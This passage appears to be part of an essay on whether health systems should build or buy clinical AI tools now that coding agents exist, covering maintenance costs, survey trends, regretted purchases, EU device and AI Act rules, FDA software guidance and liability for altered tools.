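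Jason Moore, who writes about AI for health executives, thinks agents change the choice between building and buying. In *Vibe Coding and Agentic AI are Changing Strategy for Commercial AI Adoption*, Moore (2026) advises health systems to experiment quickly, build where their own work gives them an advantage, buy where a mature product is worth having, and avoid designs that make either choice permanent. This advice seems right but incomplete, because agents have reduced the work of writing software much more than the work of maintaining it. If a hospital made 20 tools that each needed as much maintenance as the imaging platform, maintaining them would take six months of an engineer's time every year. Agents can do some of that maintenance, but a person must still decide whether the repaired tool is safe.

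### What health systems built, bought and regretted

In December 2026, *The health system build-vs-buy equation is changing* (Dyrda, 2026) reported that technology leaders at Jefferson Health, Brown University and Powers Health say they are more likely to build applications than before. TechTarget's October survey, by contrast, found a trend towards buying. The survey is better evidence about the industry as a whole, because a magazine that looks for executives who build will find some whatever the overall trend. The hospital association's figures show no clear change in either direction, with 54% of predictive AI users having self-developed models in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. However, all of these surveys were done before the best coding agents were available.

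Money is getting tighter for both routes. HR 1, the 2025 budget law, makes large cuts to Medicaid. Bruce (2026), in *HR 1 is changing how health systems buy AI*, reports that leaders at Mount Sinai, HonorHealth and elsewhere now hold AI purchases to a much higher standard ahead of the cuts in 2027. Safety-net hospitals, which treat many people on Medicaid or without insurance, will probably be affected most, and they already had the least to spend on engineers.

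In *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026), health system technology leaders describe dropping tools they had bought because patients ignored them or new features from Epic made them redundant. The tools include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and cameras at Renown meant to prevent falls. FMOL Health in Louisiana bought a billing tool meant to make coding easier for clinicians. Its chief information officer says in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* that the installation proved far more complex than the health system had been told, and that it got out of the contract before the launch.

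Involving users early might have prevented some of these mistakes. A few patients could have told Baptist Health whether they wanted a virtual navigator. Involving them would not have prevented redundancy, because a record-system supplier can make a home-built tool redundant as easily as a purchased one. Articles about regretted purchases also leave out regretted building projects, which are harder to see because nobody cancels a contract.

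Aaron Miri, chief digital officer of Baptist Health in Jacksonville (a different organisation with a similar name), told Becker's Hospital Review that the system now expects suppliers to develop tools jointly, revise them quickly and accept explicit accountability for results. A 25-bed hospital probably can't insist on these terms the way a large system can.

NYU Langone and Dana-Farber became suppliers themselves. Their cancer tool, Solavia Decision Suite, shows a patient's data beside the relevant research inside the health record, to help oncologists choose between treatments. Hughes reports that NYU Langone began piloting it in June 2026, and by early August the two institutions were commercialising it. Selling the tool could pay for the upkeep that so many in-house projects lack. But oncologists elsewhere will get a finished product, as the buyers of Watson for Oncology did, and will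 need to check that it suits their patients. Selling a tool can also change which laws apply to it.

### European law

Article 5(5) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation lets a health institution make and use its own device without the certification companies usually need. The device must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements. The hospital must work under a quality management system, document the device's design and performance, publish a declaration about it, review how it performs in use and correct any faults. It can't produce the device on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity, so a tool like Solavia would lose the exemption once another hospital received it.

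The hospital must also justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs equally well. This condition gets harder to satisfy as commercial products improve. A German hospital that wanted its own Sepsis Watch would have to explain why the sepsis alerts on sale would not serve its patients as well. Having nurses help design the tool would not be enough unless their involvement made it perform better for those patients. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the rules for in-house devices.

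The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties and divides them between a provider, who develops an AI system or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer, who uses it. A hospital that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks, check the training data, keep technical records and have the system assessed. The deployer has to follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its performance and report serious problems.

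Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act because the device rules already require an outside body to assess it. An in-house device needs no outside assessment, so it will usually not count as high-risk. Emergency triage systems are an exception because the Act lists them separately. The duties for high-risk medical devices were due to apply from August 2027, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. The duties for emergency triage systems apply from 2 December 2027.

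### American law

US regulation of medical software depends more on what the software does than on who made it. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from FDA regulation. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals, support decisions by health professionals rather than patients, and let those professionals independently review the reasons for its advice.

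The FDA relaxed its reading of this law in January 2026. Its earlier guidance had generally treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. Under the new guidance, the agency will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. A tool like Solavia could plausibly qualify, as long as the oncologist can see the research behind its advice. Urgent alerts are less likely to qualify, because a doctor may have no time to review the reasons for them. The collapsed-lung model that the agent built can't qualify because it analyzes X-rays, no matter how closely a clinician directed the work.

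The FDA doesn't treat licensed practitioners as manufacturers if they make or alter software only for their own practice and don't promote it to others. This exemption covers a doctor who makes a small tool with a coding agent. It is less clear how far it protects a hospital system that runs a home-built model in 20 hospitals, and it doesn't protect anyone who sells their software.

### Who answers for a product that a hospital has altered

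In the EU, who is responsible for an altered tool depends mainly on whether the supplier planned for the change. The table shows who is usually responsible, though the details of a case can change this.

| What the hospital does | Who has the maker's duties in the EU |
|---|---|
| Picks a threshold within the range the supplier allows | Supplier |
| Tunes the model on local records by a method the supplier planned and had assessed | Supplier |
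| Retrains it in some other way that affects its safety or performance | Hospital |
| Uses a tool approved for adults to diagnose children | Hospital |
| Connects a general language model to patient records and has it suggest diagnoses | Hospital |
| Builds a tool for its own use | Hospital |

The company that supplies a general model usually hasn't offered it as a diagnostic device. A hospital that writes a prompt to use it as one has given it that purpose, so the hospital has to show that the model is fit for diagnosis. This responsibility, in the fifth row, will surprise some hospitals, because writing a prompt feels like using a product rather than making one.

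A new EU law on defective products treats software as a product. It covers products sold or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control is liable as its maker. Suppliers therefore have reason to limit what customers can change, which makes local adaptation harder.

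The United States has no equivalent national rule. A patient can sue the doctor for malpractice, the hospital for choosing or maintaining the tool carelessly, and the supplier for a defective product. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, and contracts often move the cost of a claim from the supplier to the hospital. If the hospital has changed the tool, the supplier will argue that the change caused the harm. A hospital that built the tool itself may have no supplier to share that cost.

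In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulizio, Dua and colleagues held focus groups with 19 clinicians, developers, administrators and patient advocates at the Texas Medical Center in Houston, who disagreed about whether clinicians should take full responsibility for errors that result from AI. Texas has partly answered the question by requiring clinicians to disclose their use of AI in diagnosis and to review the records it generates. But a doctor can review a note much more easily than a risk score, and it seems unfair to blame a ward doctor for a threshold that a committee set two years earlier.

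If a patient is harmed, someone will have to reconstruct what the tool did, whoever is legally responsible. A hospital that changes its tools should keep a dated record of every model version, prompt and threshold. Otherwise it may be unable to show whether the supplier's model, its own changes or the doctor's decision caused the harm.
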